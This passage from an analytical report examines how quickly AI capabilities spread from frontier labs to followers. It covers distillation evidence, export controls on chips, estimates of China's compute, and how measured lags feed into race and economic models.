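Distillation looks more promising because it helps the weaker side more. Epoch tentatively estimates that it can make a developer's computing power several times more effective. One piece of evidence is Olmo 3, an open model that beat the best open models of its size after training on a sixth as many tokens. Distillation was only one part of its training, so it could account for at most a factor of six. Another piece of evidence is that people preferred OpenAI's GPT-5 to the much cheaper GPT-5-mini only 56 percent of the time, though the smaller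 model does noticeably worse on some tests, particularly of factual knowledge.

If distillation made computing power go three times further, a tenfold disadvantage in computing power would shrink to about 3.3-fold. Epoch concludes that distillation probably narrows such a gap without closing it. This seems reasonable, but the evidence mixes savings in data with savings in model size, and Epoch itself calls it patchy. Guyot (2026) similarly concludes in *Privée de puces NVIDIA, la Chine fait travailler ChatGPT et Claude* that distillation reduces some costs for Chinese developers but doesn't remove their shortage of computing power.

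### Why distillation's share may be small

Lambert's view of distillation changed in emphasis during 2026. In February, he thought it probably explained a large part of how open-weight developers kept up, but he expected it to matter less as reinforcement learning grew. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from its own attempts, so a follower has to build the tasks and run the training itself. In *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (Interconnects AI, 2026), he called distillation "not a panacea" and predicted that regulating it would not decide the balance between open and closed models.

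Microsoft has shown that a developer can build a strong model without distilling a rival's. Microsoft AI (2026) reports that it trained MAI-Thinking-1 from scratch, without using other companies' models as teachers. The model scored 97.0 percent on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition. But followers have come closest to catching up in mathematics, and Microsoft has plenty of money and chips. It also had rights to some of OpenAI's confidential research methods under a 2025 agreement. MAI-Thinking-1 is therefore better evidence that developers don't need distillation than that they don't need to copy at all.

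Kimi K3 also contains original work. *Kimi K3 Reveals How a Giant Frontier AI Model Works* describes a change to the model's internal connections that matched a standard design's performance with 20 percent less training computation, which is equivalent to having 1.25 times as much computing power. Moonshot would need five independent improvements of that size to equal a threefold gain from distillation. That is a lot, but not impossible for a large research team.

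Observers disagreed about how much different factors contributed to Kimi K3's success. Giulia Neaher of the Stimson Center, an American think tank, told DW that much of it came from talent, infrastructure and resources. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, called the model "somewhat distilled" and put it about six months behind the closed frontier. Neither could measure these contributions.

### Do weak hacking scores reveal distillation?

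Kimi K3 did much worse at hacking than at most other tasks, and The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* offers distillation as an explanation. Anthropic's safeguards block advanced hacking requests, so if Moonshot trained Kimi K3 mainly on Claude's answers, the training data would have included many examples of programming but few of advanced hacking. The American models could still do well in the tests because the testers had switched off those models' safeguards.

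This kind of evidence is promising because copying would leave a mark that independent research would not. But a developer that deliberately removed hacking material from its training data would produce the same pattern. Moonshot later did this with Kimi K3.1 Pro to limit misuse, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (The Next Web, October 2026). The filtering lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent. Its predecessor had scored 33 percent.

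A filter of that strength could explain part of Kimi K3's weakness, but probably not all of it. The filter cut K3.1 Pro's odds of success from 9.5:1 to 4.3:1, a factor of 2.2. On ExploitBench, the leading American models' odds were about 6.7 times Kimi K3's. On a logarithmic scale, the filter's effect is about two fifths of that gap. The comparison is rough because the two figures come from different tests.

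Moonshot also hasn't said that it filtered Kimi K3's training data. British and American testers found that the model helped them develop attacks and never refused. A company worried enough about misuse to filter the training data would probably also have taught the model to refuse some requests. Filtering is still a possible explanation for K3, but no direct evidence supports it.

K3.1 Pro is harder to reconcile with the distillation explanation. Moonshot announced it only 99 days after Kimi K3, and it would have scored 90.5 percent without the filter. If Moonshot's models had been weak at hacking because they lacked Claude's hacking answers, they should have stayed weak for as long as Anthropic blocked those answers. Moonshot may have distilled another model, such as Z.ai's GLM-5.3, which anyone could download. Or the model's hacking may have improved through Moonshot's own reinforcement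 learning, or as a side effect of better programming.

The weakness also began before Fable 5. In November 2025, Kimi K2 Thinking trailed GPT-5 by more than 30 percentage points on a hacking test but matched it on general knowledge. Chinese developers may have given hacking less attention than the subjects on which customers and journalists compare models.

A better test would use several subjects that American safeguards block and several that they don't, all of similar difficulty, and include models like MAI-Thinking-1 whose developers say they did not distil. If only the accused companies' models were weak in the blocked subjects, distillation would be the likely reason. Kimi K3's hacking scores alone are weak evidence of distillation and are almost no help in estimating how much of the model's other ability came from Claude.

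### A range for the diffusion rate

Together, these channels rule out some values of the diffusion rate φ, though none gives a direct estimate. If the lag stays at six months, φ is twice the share of the follower's progress that comes from copying, so φ can't exceed 2.

A value close to 2 would mean that followers did almost no useful research of their own, which conflicts with their spending on experiments and with the methods DeepSeek and Moonshot have invented. A value of zero is also hard to believe, because the models distilled from R1 show that distillation transfers real ability, and several companies appear to have collected enough answers to distill on a large scale.

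The jump to reasoning models gives a higher figure. R1 cut the gap on Epoch's index from 9.6 points to 3.0, 130 days after o1-preview. If copying accounted for the whole reduction, φ would be about 3.3. But some of it came from DeepSeek's own research, and measuring on the day of a strong release makes the recovery look faster. The usual rate can't be 3.3, because that is above the maximum for a steady six-month lag. At most, the figure shows how fast a single technique can spread once rivals know that it works and have already done some of the research.

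A modeller could reasonably test values of φ from 0.2 to 1.6, which correspond to copied shares of 10 and 80 percent. Both ends are judgments, and the evidence doesn't favour any value between them. Gan's example, in which copying supplies 81 percent of the follower's progress, is at the top of the range. The upper half is more plausible for two American companies that often hire each other's staff. Distillation could still justify a high value for a Chinese follower, but Lambert's argument about reinforcement learning is a reason to expect that value to fall.

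The range for φ is too wide to estimate how much a leader would gain by preventing copying. Suppose the follower is seven points behind and the frontier rises by 14 points a year. If the leader could stop all copying, the gap would widen by 1.4 points in the first year at a φ of 0.2, and by 11.2 points at a φ of 1.6. At 14 points a year, that is about five weeks of extra lead in the first case and almost ten months in the second.

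## Compute and export controls

A follower can copy every method it sees and still fall behind if it has too few chips, because it needs computing power to train models and run experiments. The American government has restricted China's access to advanced chips since 2022. To include such restrictions in a race model, modelers have to estimate how many months of delay a shortage of computing power causes.

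### From a shortage to months

*Effective compute* is training computation multiplied by the efficiency of the methods that use it. Suppose the leader's effective compute multiplies by *G* every year, and the follower has 1/*R* as much as the leader. Then

backward lag in years = ln(*R*) ÷ ln(*G*).

If the follower has a tenth of the leader's effective compute and *G* is 15, the lag is 2.30 ÷ 2.71 = 0.85 years, or about 10 months. Because the formula uses logarithms, a follower with a hundredth of the leader's compute has only twice the lag, about 20 months.

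*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) uses estimates from earlier studies that imply a growth rate close to fifteenfold a year. The computation used to train the largest models grew fivefold a year between 2010 and 2022, and better methods made each unit of computation 2.8 times as effective each year, which multiplies to 14-fold annual growth.

Newer evidence suggests that computation is growing more slowly. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* puts OpenAI's spending on computing for research at about $5 billion in 2024 and a projected $9 billion in 2025, a 1.8-fold increase. If each dollar also bought 1.4 times as much computation, as Gundlach and colleagues assume, and methods still improved 2.8-fold, *G* would be about 7. But methods may be improving faster than before. If they improved sixfold a year and computation grew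 fivefold, *G* would be 30.

| Yearly growth (*G*) | Lag, 3-fold shortage | Lag, 10-fold shortage | Lag, 30-fold shortage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 6.8 months | 14.2 months | 21.0 months |
| 14 | 5.0 months | 10.5 months | 15.5 months |
| 30 | 3.9 months | 8.1 months | 12.0 months |

Chinese models trail by about six months on general indices, a shorter lag than any in the column for a tenfold shortage. At a *G* of 14, a six-month lag corresponds to a 3.7-fold shortage of effective compute. A follower that is six months behind with a tenth of the leader's chips must therefore be making up a factor of about 2.7 in some other way. Distillation alone could do that if it multiplies effective compute several times, as Epoch tentatively estimates.

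The forward lag can be much longer because it depends on the follower's own growth rate. If a follower that is six months behind can't get more chips, it can progress only by improving its methods. If those improve 2.8-fold a year, it needs 15 months to close the same 3.7-fold gap.

### Testing the formula on Kimi K2.5

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 6.6 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train GPT-5, released in August 2025. Moonshot used about 5.8 × 10²⁴ to train Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026. GPT-5 took about 11 times as much computation but scores only 1.8 points higher on the ECI (150.0 to 148.2).

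Better methods should explain part of the elevenfold ratio, since Kimi K2.5 came out 173 days later. The ratio already counts the difference in computation, so this test should use the growth from better methods alone, a factor of 2.8 a year, rather than the fourteenfold growth in effective compute. Over 173 days, that gives a factor of 1.6. The 1.8-point difference in scores accounts for roughly another factor of 1.4, if a fourteenfold increase in effective compute corresponds to the 14 points that the frontier gains in a year. Together these explain a factor of about 2.3, which leaves a factor of five unexplained.

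Moonshot's methods may have been better than average. The company may also have gained from imitating other models, because a student model benefits from the computation that went into its teacher, and the estimate for Kimi K2.5 excludes that computation.

Moonshot may also have concentrated on well-known benchmarks. The Hugging Face article *Kimi K2.5: Still Worth It After Two Weeks?* reports that the model scored 96 percent on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition, where GPT-5.2 scored 100. On WeirdML, a less familiar test, it scored 46 percent and GPT-5.2 scored 72. An index with too many well-known benchmarks will make Kimi K2.5 look closer to OpenAI's models than it is.

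Finally, the estimate for GPT-5 could be wrong, but such an error is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Epoch labels the estimate "speculative", and if OpenAI used a fifth as much computation as Epoch estimates, there would be no difference left to explain. But a similar difference appears between two models with more reliable estimates. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, took about 3.3 × 10²⁵ operations to train and scores 142.0. DeepSeek's updated R1, released three months later, took 4.0 × 10²⁴ operations and scores 142.2. Three months of better methods explain a factor of 1.3 of that eightfold difference, which leaves a factor of about six unexplained.

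A comparison of two models is poor evidence about the value of computing power. xAI's Grok 4 scores slightly below Kimi K2.5, although Epoch speculatively estimates that it used 86 times as much computation. This may be because xAI used its chips inefficiently.

These figures also cover only the final training run. GPT-5's final run used less computation than GPT-4.5's, but Epoch AI thinks OpenAI probably used more in total because it ran more experiments. Anthropic's total spending on computing in 2025 was more than ten times that of MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, according to Epoch. A race model should use total computing power where possible, because a company that can run more experiments finds better methods sooner.

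### American chip rules since 2022

In October 2022, the US Commerce Department restricted exports to China of chips that exceeded limits on arithmetic speed and on the speed of their connections to other chips. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* describes how Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, responded by selling China the A800 and H800, which had slower connections but almost the same arithmetic speed as the restricted chips. Commerce restricted those too in October 2023. Nvidia then designed the H20, which has about 15 percent of the arithmetic speed of its H200 but moves data to and from memory quickly. This makes the H20 much better suited to running models than to training them.

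The policy then reversed several times. In April 2025, the Commerce Department required a licence for the H20, which stopped sales. It lifted the restriction in July, but according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), the Chinese government then restricted imports of the chip.

In December 2025, President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China the much stronger H200, and in January 2026 Commerce began to review applications one by one. The chips had to pass through the United States so that the government could collect a 25 percent tariff (Technopolis News, *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit*, 2026). American officials approved sales to ten large Chinese companies in May, but Forkast reports that the deals then had to wait for Chinese regulators. The first chips did not arrive until August. Most of each company's allowance, thought to be up to 100,000 chips,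 still had to stay outside mainland China (James, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, 2026).

China's access to American chips tightened again in November 2026. Outlook India's *US-China AI Chip War* (2026) reports a new American rule meant to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in overseas data centres. The next day, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said that the company had stopped shipping licensed chips of the H200's generation to China. Ya Libnan's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion worth of these chips in the quarter that ended on 25 October. Kress didn't say why the shipments had stopped or whether they might resume.

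### How much computing power China has

ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology, added up every known source of Chinese computing power. It counted chips in H100-equivalents, a unit based on the peak arithmetic speed of Nvidia's H100 chip.

| Source | Central estimate | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 |
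| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 |
| Chips rented overseas | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

A second ChinaTalk author independently estimated how many chips China would need to train and run its models and also arrived at about 2.8 million. The agreement is encouraging, but ChinaTalk considers the total reliable only to within a factor of ten.

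The least certain entries are smuggled chips and chips rented overseas, which together make up more than half of the total. Epoch's central estimate for smuggling is higher, at 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The range is wide mostly because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undiscovered. Epoch assumes that about a quarter is discovered, but allows for 10 to 80 percent. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* describes a gap in trade records that may reflect undiscovered smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

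Counting chips in H100-equivalents is also imperfect. An H20 counts as only 0.15 of an H100, although ChinaTalk considers it arguably better at running models. The count may overstate Chinese-made chips, because their software is less reliable and companies may not get the full advertised speed.

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had fewer than 4 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* estimates that Google alone has about 5 million, and that five American companies own more than 70 percent of the world's AI computing power. The world total is about 20 million, so those five own at least 14 million, five times as much as China has.

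A fivefold compute shortage gives a lag of seven months at a *G* of 14, close to the measured lag. But individual companies train the models, and their shortages are often larger than their country's. Anthropic's tenfold advantage over MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined corresponds to a lag of at least 10.5 months. The fivefold ratio is more suitable for modeling a race in which each country could pool its chips; otherwise, the company ratio is more suitable.

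### From a new rule to a weaker model

A new chip rule affects capabilities slowly, partly because it doesn't remove the chips a follower already has. It may also fail to cover products that are almost as good as the restricted ones. Chinese customers bought about 121,000 A800s and 116,000 H800s during the year in which Nvidia could sell them. Each H800 has as much computing power as an H100.

Buyers can also turn to smugglers. The *Financial Times* found that at least $1 billion worth of restricted Nvidia chips reached China during the H20 ban in 2025. American prosecutors have since accused employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips to a company that was sending them on to China.

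Until November 2026, Chinese companies could usually rent chips overseas legally. ChinaTalk doubts that they could use these chips for large training runs, because data takes too long to travel long distances. This seems too pessimistic, since a company could keep a whole training run inside one overseas data centre. If so, the November rule threatens the largest part of China's supply, as long as the American government can find out who is renting the chips. ChinaTalk notes that cloud companies don't disclose this.

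Stockpiles of parts also delay the effect of export controls. Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, depends on fast memory that Chinese factories make only in small quantities. According to Epoch AI, Huawei stockpiled and smuggled foreign memory in 2024 and 2025. Epoch expects the remaining stocks, together with memory smuggled in 2025, to supply about 430,000 of the 1.5 million chips that Huawei will make in 2026, and then to run out. Limits on memory exports could therefore hurt Huawei more in 2027 than they did when the American government imposed them.

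Finally, developers need time to turn chips into models. Epoch uses three months as the typical length of a training run, and companies do most of their experiments before the run starts. Even if the November rule had ended every rental contract at once, the effect on benchmark scores would probably be small until spring 2027.

The lag formula gives an upper limit on how quickly a complete freeze could work. If a follower never gets another chip but benefits from the same improvements in methods as the leader, the figures of Gundlach and colleagues imply that the backward lag grows by ln(5) ÷ ln(14) years each year, or about seven months. If the leader's computing power grows only 2.5-fold a year, the lag grows by a little under six months a year.

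The forward lag, the time the follower would need to reach the leader's level, grows faster because the frozen follower also moves more slowly. In the same two cases, it grows by about 19 or 11 months for each year of a freeze. A leader that wants time for safety work could therefore gain more of it from chip controls than the measured gap shows.

### Have the controls lengthened the lag?

Prices show that the controls have made chips harder to get. Smuggled chips can cost 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, according to Epoch's data. A company that pays double gets half as many chips for its money, which adds about three months to its lag at a *G* of 14. Paying 1.5 times the manufacturer's price adds just under two months.

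Chinese developers and resellers disagree about how serious the chip shortage is. Epoch quotes Tang Jie of Zhipu AI as saying that the gap between American and Chinese AI may be "actually widening", which Epoch links to China's more limited access to chips. But *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the American think tank CNAS, cites several Chinese start-ups and resellers who said restricted chips were easy to get. Resellers have an interest in sounding well supplied, but both accounts could be accurate, because a start-up may need a few hundred chips while a leading developer needs tens of thousands.

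The controls probably also push Chinese developers to use chips somewhat more efficiently, as critics argue, but the effect would have to be very large to cancel the shortage. At the usual rate of improvement, a company with a tenth of the leader's computing power would need methods more than two years ahead of the leader's to catch up. It would also have to keep those methods secret so that the leader couldn't adopt them, but DeepSeek and Moonshot publish many of theirs.

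A stronger argument is that the controls encourage Chinese chip production. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia market share in China falls to less than 60 percent* reports that Chinese manufacturers delivered 1.65 million AI chips. Both the controls and Beijing's own limits on Nvidia imports gave Chinese customers a reason to buy these chips.

But on ChinaTalk's figures, an average Chinese AI chip has only about 0.37 times the computing power of an Nvidia H100, so 1.65 million of them are equivalent to roughly 600,000 H100s. Epoch expects Huawei to produce 880,000 H100-equivalents in 2026 and Nvidia 23 million, so Huawei's output would be less than 4 percent of Nvidia's. If Huawei had only Chinese-made memory, its output could stay near 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028. Epoch also expects Huawei's chips to remain three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030.

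Chinese chips are also much more useful for running models than for training them. Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown silicon suppliers gain traction* reports real competition with Nvidia only in running models. In *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, Epoch AI expects Chinese developers to keep preferring Western chips for training, because the software for Chinese chips has more bugs and poorer documentation. Domestic supply could weaken the controls in the 2030s, but it is far from replacing restricted chips now.

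Measured capability gaps can't show whether the export controls worked. China's longest measured lag, 14 months, was behind GPT-4, which OpenAI had finished pretraining before the first controls. Chinese companies could buy H800s for part of those 14 months. Later lags were shorter despite stricter rules, but that doesn't show that the controls failed. Reasoning models and distillation arrived in the same period, and the lags might have been even shorter without the controls.

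Epoch AI's measurements of the Chinese lag begin in 2023, after the first export controls took effect, so they can't be used to compare the lag before and after. There is also no group of similar Chinese companies that the controls didn't affect. Comparing China with a country not under the controls doesn't work well. The French company Mistral could buy Nvidia's best chips, but its Mistral Medium 3 scored 134.9 on Epoch AI's capabilities index (ECI) in May 2025, while DeepSeek-R1 had scored 139.3 in January. Mistral had less money and a smaller home market, so the comparison shows only that access to chips isn't enough.

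Frequent rule changes also make it hard to isolate the effect of any one of them. Nvidia's licensed H200 shipments began in August 2026 and had ended by mid-November. Any models that Chinese companies trained on those chips will come out while the new rule on overseas data centres is taking effect, so the effects of the shipments and the rule will be hard to separate. The $2.4 billion of sales would amount to about 96,000 chips at about $25,000 each, the price that Epoch's smuggling data imply for the similar H100. That is about 3 percent of ChinaTalk's total for China, which is probably too little to detect in benchmark scores even without the new rule.

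The November rule may eventually provide better evidence, because some Chinese developers rent far more computing power overseas than others. If the developers that rented the most fell behind the others during 2027, the rule would be a likely cause. Researchers would need to know how much each company had been renting to make that comparison.

Epoch AI weakly guesses that the difference in total computing power between the United States and China hasn't changed much, and that this is why the capability gap hasn't either. It thinks the gap is unlikely to narrow much over the next two or three years and could widen as American companies build much larger data centres. This reading of the evidence is reasonable and suggests that export controls have so far kept China from catching up rather than pushed it further back.

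### Own research and imitation

In the gap equation, a shortage of chips mainly reduces *b*, the speed of the follower's own research, because the follower can run fewer experiments. The effect on the gap depends on how much the follower was relying on that research.

Suppose a new rule halves *b* in each of the three earlier cases, where the leader gains 15 points a year and the gap starts at eight points.

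| Case | *b* before and after | Diffusion rate (φ) | Gap after one year | Eventual gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7, then 3.5 | 1 | 10.2 | 11.5 |
| B | 13, then 6.5 | 0.25 | 13.8 | 34 |
| C | 15, then 7.5 | 0 | 15.5 | Keeps growing |

The rule works best against a follower that copies little. Blocking imitation has the largest effect when the follower copies the most (case A) and no effect in case C. A government that doesn't know the diffusion rate therefore can't tell whether limiting chips or preventing distillation would help it more.

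The table assumes that a chip shortage leaves φ unchanged, but a shortage could raise or lower it. A follower that learns of a new method still has to train a model with it, and Cottier found that computing power was the main obstacle to replicating GPT-3. If the rule also halved φ in case A, the gap would reach 13.9 points after a year and eventually 23. But distillation takes relatively little computation, so a company that can no longer run many experiments may put more effort into copying.

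A modeller should therefore represent chip controls by reducing *b* and testing several values of φ, including some higher than before the rule, rather than by adding a single number of extra months. The effect on *b* may also grow over time. Epoch points out that leading companies can run many copies of their best models to speed up their own research, so a constant ratio of chips could produce a widening gap in capability.

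### Do compute advantages last?

Three theoretical studies examine whether a richer developer stays ahead as AI becomes cheaper to train. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) starts from the falling cost of reaching a fixed level of performance. For example, training an image classifier to 93 percent accuracy cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

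Cheaper training lets more developers reach a level of capability that only the richest could previously afford (the *access effect*), but it also gives every developer, including the richest, more capability for the same money (the *performance effect*). A follower reaches the old frontier just as the leader sets a new one. If spending stays constant and everyone benefits equally from better methods, the leader keeps discovering new capabilities first.

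According to Pilz and colleagues, the leader's advantage grows if the leader increases its spending faster than the others or keeps its best methods secret, and shrinks if performance has a ceiling. For example, programs have recognised handwritten digits with over 99 percent accuracy since the early 2000s, so extra computing power adds almost nothing.

Gundlach and colleagues argue that diminishing returns have much the same effect as a ceiling. They compare a leader whose spending on training grows 3.6-fold a year with a "meek" developer that always spends $1,000. Performance in their model is the loss, which measures how badly a language model predicts text:

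*L* = 1070 × *C*^(−0.155) + 1.7,

where *C* is effective compute and 1.7 is the part of the loss that no amount of computation removes. Both developers start level and benefit from cheaper chips and better methods, so the leader's effective compute grows 14-fold a year and the meek developer's 3.9-fold.

The difference between the leader's loss and the meek developer's grows at first, peaks after about 3.3 years and then shrinks towards zero. At the peak, the leader is spending 70 times as much as the meek developer. Its spending advantage keeps growing after that, but each further increase lowers its loss by less than shared progress lowers the meek developer's.

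The meek developer's lag in time keeps growing even as its gap in loss shrinks. After ten years, it has reached the level that the leader had after 5.2 years, so it is 4.8 years behind. Modellers could therefore reach opposite conclusions about whether the meek developer is catching up, depending on whether they measure the lead in months or in loss.

Gundlach and colleagues found some support for convergence in real models. On a general-knowledge test, models in a fixed price range moved closer to the best model of any price. But when they compared models by size, a rough proxy for training compute, the evidence was inconclusive, and the gap may even have grown. They also doubt that their argument applies to reinforcement learning, in which models learn by trial and error rather than from human text. This is a serious limitation because reinforcement learning has become much more important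 since 2024.

Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) show in *Two AI Metrics Diverged* that whether developers' performance converges depends on how it is measured. (Three of them also wrote the meek-models study.) If a measure has an upper limit, such as 100 percent on a test, two developers whose effective compute keeps growing exponentially will always converge on that limit, even if one's compute grows much faster. If a measure has no limit, the gap closes only if performance rises more slowly than the extremely slow log log *C*, where *C* is effective compute. On any faster-growing measure, the richer developer keeps its advantage.

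Two models can converge on one measure while diverging on another. Suppose a task consists of many steps, and a model fails at each with probability ε. The longest task it can finish with 50 percent probability has about 0.69/ε steps. If the leader's error rate is 0.1 percent and the follower's is 0.2 percent, they can finish tasks of about 690 and 350 steps. If their error rates later fall to 0.01 and 0.05 percent, the gap between those rates shrinks from 0.1 to 0.04 percentage points, but the leader can now finish tasks five times as long as the follower can, up from twice as long.

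Fogelson and colleagues apply this result to export controls. If a capability has a natural limit, controls can only delay a rival, as long as its chips and methods keep improving at some exponential rate. If the capability has no limit, controls can preserve a lasting gap. Many dangers probably depend on a threshold. For example, once a model can reliably help a novice reproduce a known software flaw, further improvement may add little to that risk. But the number of targets an attacker can hit, or how well the attack adapts to defenders, has no obvious limit.

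Their results describe the distant future and give no dates. A gap can widen for years before it closes, and a race to build the first AI capable of a particular task could end during that time. A small lead may also decide such a race. Pilz and colleagues give the example of automated trading, where a slightly faster system can take most of the profit. In a contest like that, it would matter little if the follower's scores eventually converged with the leader's.

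## How well the estimates serve as inputs to race models

The measured leads are rough, and nobody has measured the rate of imitation directly, so modellers have to check which of their results hold despite that uncertainty. Two economic models from 2026 use or discuss measured gaps, and both show how much a number's meaning can change when it becomes a model input.

### The commercial value of a lead

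*The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) estimates how fast AI models lose commercial value. It tracks weekly sales on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can easily switch between models, and uses item response theory to place the models on one capability scale. A leading model loses half its revenue share within 12 weeks of its launch period and 96 percent within a year, mostly to newer models from rival companies.

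The unit of capability is one standard deviation across the models on sale, and the frontier rises by 1.03 units a year. Between early 2024 and spring 2026, the gap between the frontier and the best open-weight model fell from 0.76 units to 0.39, or from about nine months to four and a half at the frontier's rate of progress. This is weaker evidence of catching up than it looks, because it compares only two quarters, and in early 2024 no open-weight model had yet matched GPT-4. A later starting point would probably show a much smaller fall.

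The study also estimates what a lead is worth to a company, which most race models have to assume. If two AI models cost the same and differ only in capability, a customer picks the better one with probability 1/(1 + exp(−2.74Δ)), where Δ is the difference in capability. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* uses the same formula for the frontrunner's chance of winning, with an unmeasured σ that determines how much a lead matters. The sales data imply a σ of 0.36 units, or about four months of frontier progress, so a company four months ahead would win about 73 percent of customers choosing between two such models. But this σ applies to sales, and a four-month lead could be worth far more or far less in a race to build the first AI that can automate research.

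The same estimates give a rough idea of how much market share developers would lose by pausing. A large developer that stopped improving its models while its rivals continued would lose about 64 percent of its share in six months. If every closed developer stopped, each would lose about 23 percent, because customers would move to open-weight models. When Zhang and colleagues also assume that the gap narrows by as much as it has since 2024, the loss rises from 23 to 42 percent. OpenRouter's customers switch more readily than most, so these estimates are probably too high for developers whose customers have long contracts.

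The figures for a joint stop also assume that open-weight models would keep improving at the frontier's usual speed after the closed developers stop. That would be right if open-weight developers copied nothing, but if they rely on copying, they would slow down and the closed developers would lose less from a joint stop.

### A game played in months

Zhang and colleagues also simulate a contest between two equal developers. Both developers' research advances at the same steady speed, and every month each one decides whether to pay a fixed cost to release an up-to-date model or to keep selling its old one.

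In the simulation, if a release costs 0.4 to 0.8 percent of the market's annual revenue, each developer releases four to six times a year, and the lead changes hands 8 to 12 times. If it costs 4 to 6 percent, each releases a little more than once a year, and the lead changes hands two or three times. At costs of 1 to 3 percent, the simulation doesn't settle on a fixed pair of strategies, because each developer's best reply keeps changing the other's.

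Leads therefore last about four times as long at the higher costs, even though no developer in the game copies another. The game does not help estimate how long a laboratory could stop its research, because research never stops in the game and any developer can reach the frontier by paying for a release.

### A new check on the diffusion rate

The study's data on individual developers are more informative about imitation. Zhang and colleagues found 47 occasions when a developer's own release raised its position by at least 0.15 units relative to the average of the five leading developers. The advantage averaged 0.51 units at first, 0.33 after six months and 0.20 after a year. The decay rate was 0.74 a year (90 percent interval 0.17 to 1.42). When they counted only jumps of at least 0.25 units, the rate was 0.47 (interval −0.08 to 1.09).

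In the gap equation, a sudden jump fades at the diffusion rate φ, so these estimates can be read as values of φ. They fall between case B (φ = 0.25) and case A (φ = 1). The intervals include both cases, and the interval for larger jumps also includes case C, where the follower copies nothing.

The decay may also overstate φ. A developer that has just released a model looks unusually strong until its rivals make their next scheduled releases, which narrow the gap whether or not anyone copied. A lead that comes from a lucky benchmark score also tends to shrink without any copying. The result still makes values of φ well above 1 less likely among leading developers, but it is weaker evidence about Chinese followers, who have different access to staff and chips.

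### Release dates, access and use

*Who Does Withholding Delay?* warns against using release dates to measure who can use a capability. The UK AI Security Institute's lag of four to seven months for hacking is the time between releases of comparable models. An attacker may get a substitute sooner by stealing a model, or later because it lacks the hardware to run one. Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips for running Kimi K3, so a small hospital could download the model on the day of its release and still be unable to use it. Even a defender that can run a model isn't protected until it has tested and installed the repairs.

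The study lists six quantities that its model needs but nobody has measured. They include how long attackers and defenders each take to obtain a good enough substitute, how long defenders need to turn access into protection, and how much harm is done by attackers who could only ever use a public model.

A calculation with the study's illustrative numbers shows what can go wrong. Suppose selected defenders receive a model early and need 4.8 months on average to put protection in place, while attackers need 12.6 months to find a substitute. If each side is as likely to succeed on one day as on any other, the chance that the defenders finish first is

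attackers' average time ÷ (attackers' average time + defenders' average time),

or 72 percent, provided the public release comes late enough. If a modeller used the institute's lag as the attackers' time instead, the chance would be 45 percent at four months and 59 percent at seven. The early access would look much less valuable only because a release-date lag had taken the place of a quantity that nobody knows.

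### What AI 2027 assumed

*AI 2027*, a scenario of the next few years that the AI Futures Project wrote in 2025, had to assume a lead before most of these measurements existed. In the scenario, other companies are three to nine months behind the leading American company, and the best Chinese developer is about six months behind in the middle of 2026. The figure for China was a good guess, since CAISI's tests put GLM-5.2 six months behind at about that time. David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, put the American lead at six to nine months, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026).

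The scenario also assumes that China stays three to six months behind through 2028, which nobody can check yet. The AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* bases this assumption mainly on chips. It estimates that the United States had about 75 percent of the world's advanced AI chips in 2024 and China about 15 percent. It expects China to gather 10 percent of the world total in one national project, while the leading American project has 15 to 20 percent.

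At fourteenfold annual growth in effective compute, the formula for chip shortages converts an advantage of 1.5 to 2 times into a lead of about two to three months. Without the national project, the lag would be much longer. The AI Futures Project puts OpenAI's share of the world's chips at 5 to 10 percent and DeepSeek's at barely 1 percent, a fivefold to tenfold advantage that converts to a lead of seven to ten months. The assumed lag for 2027 therefore depends more on a guess about Chinese industrial policy than on any benchmark.

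The scenario includes two events that a constant lag would not capture. One is in February 2027, when Chinese spies steal the leading company's newest model. Such a theft would close the gap at once and also raise *b*, the follower's own research speed, because the follower could use the stolen model for research. The AI Futures Project estimates that even the previous model would have made Chinese research nearly 50 percent faster.

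The leader also uses its own AI to speed up research, and by early 2027 it improves its methods three times as fast as it would without AI. A three-month lag would then contain as much progress in methods as nine months did without AI assistance. A modeller who applies today's six-month lag to such a period has to choose between keeping the number of months fixed and keeping the capability gap fixed.

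### A six-week delay that costs a few days

*Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) and *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) both describe Anthropic's six-week delay as a delay in training, so it uses up some of the company's lead. However, subtracting six weeks from the lead in a race model would be a mistake.

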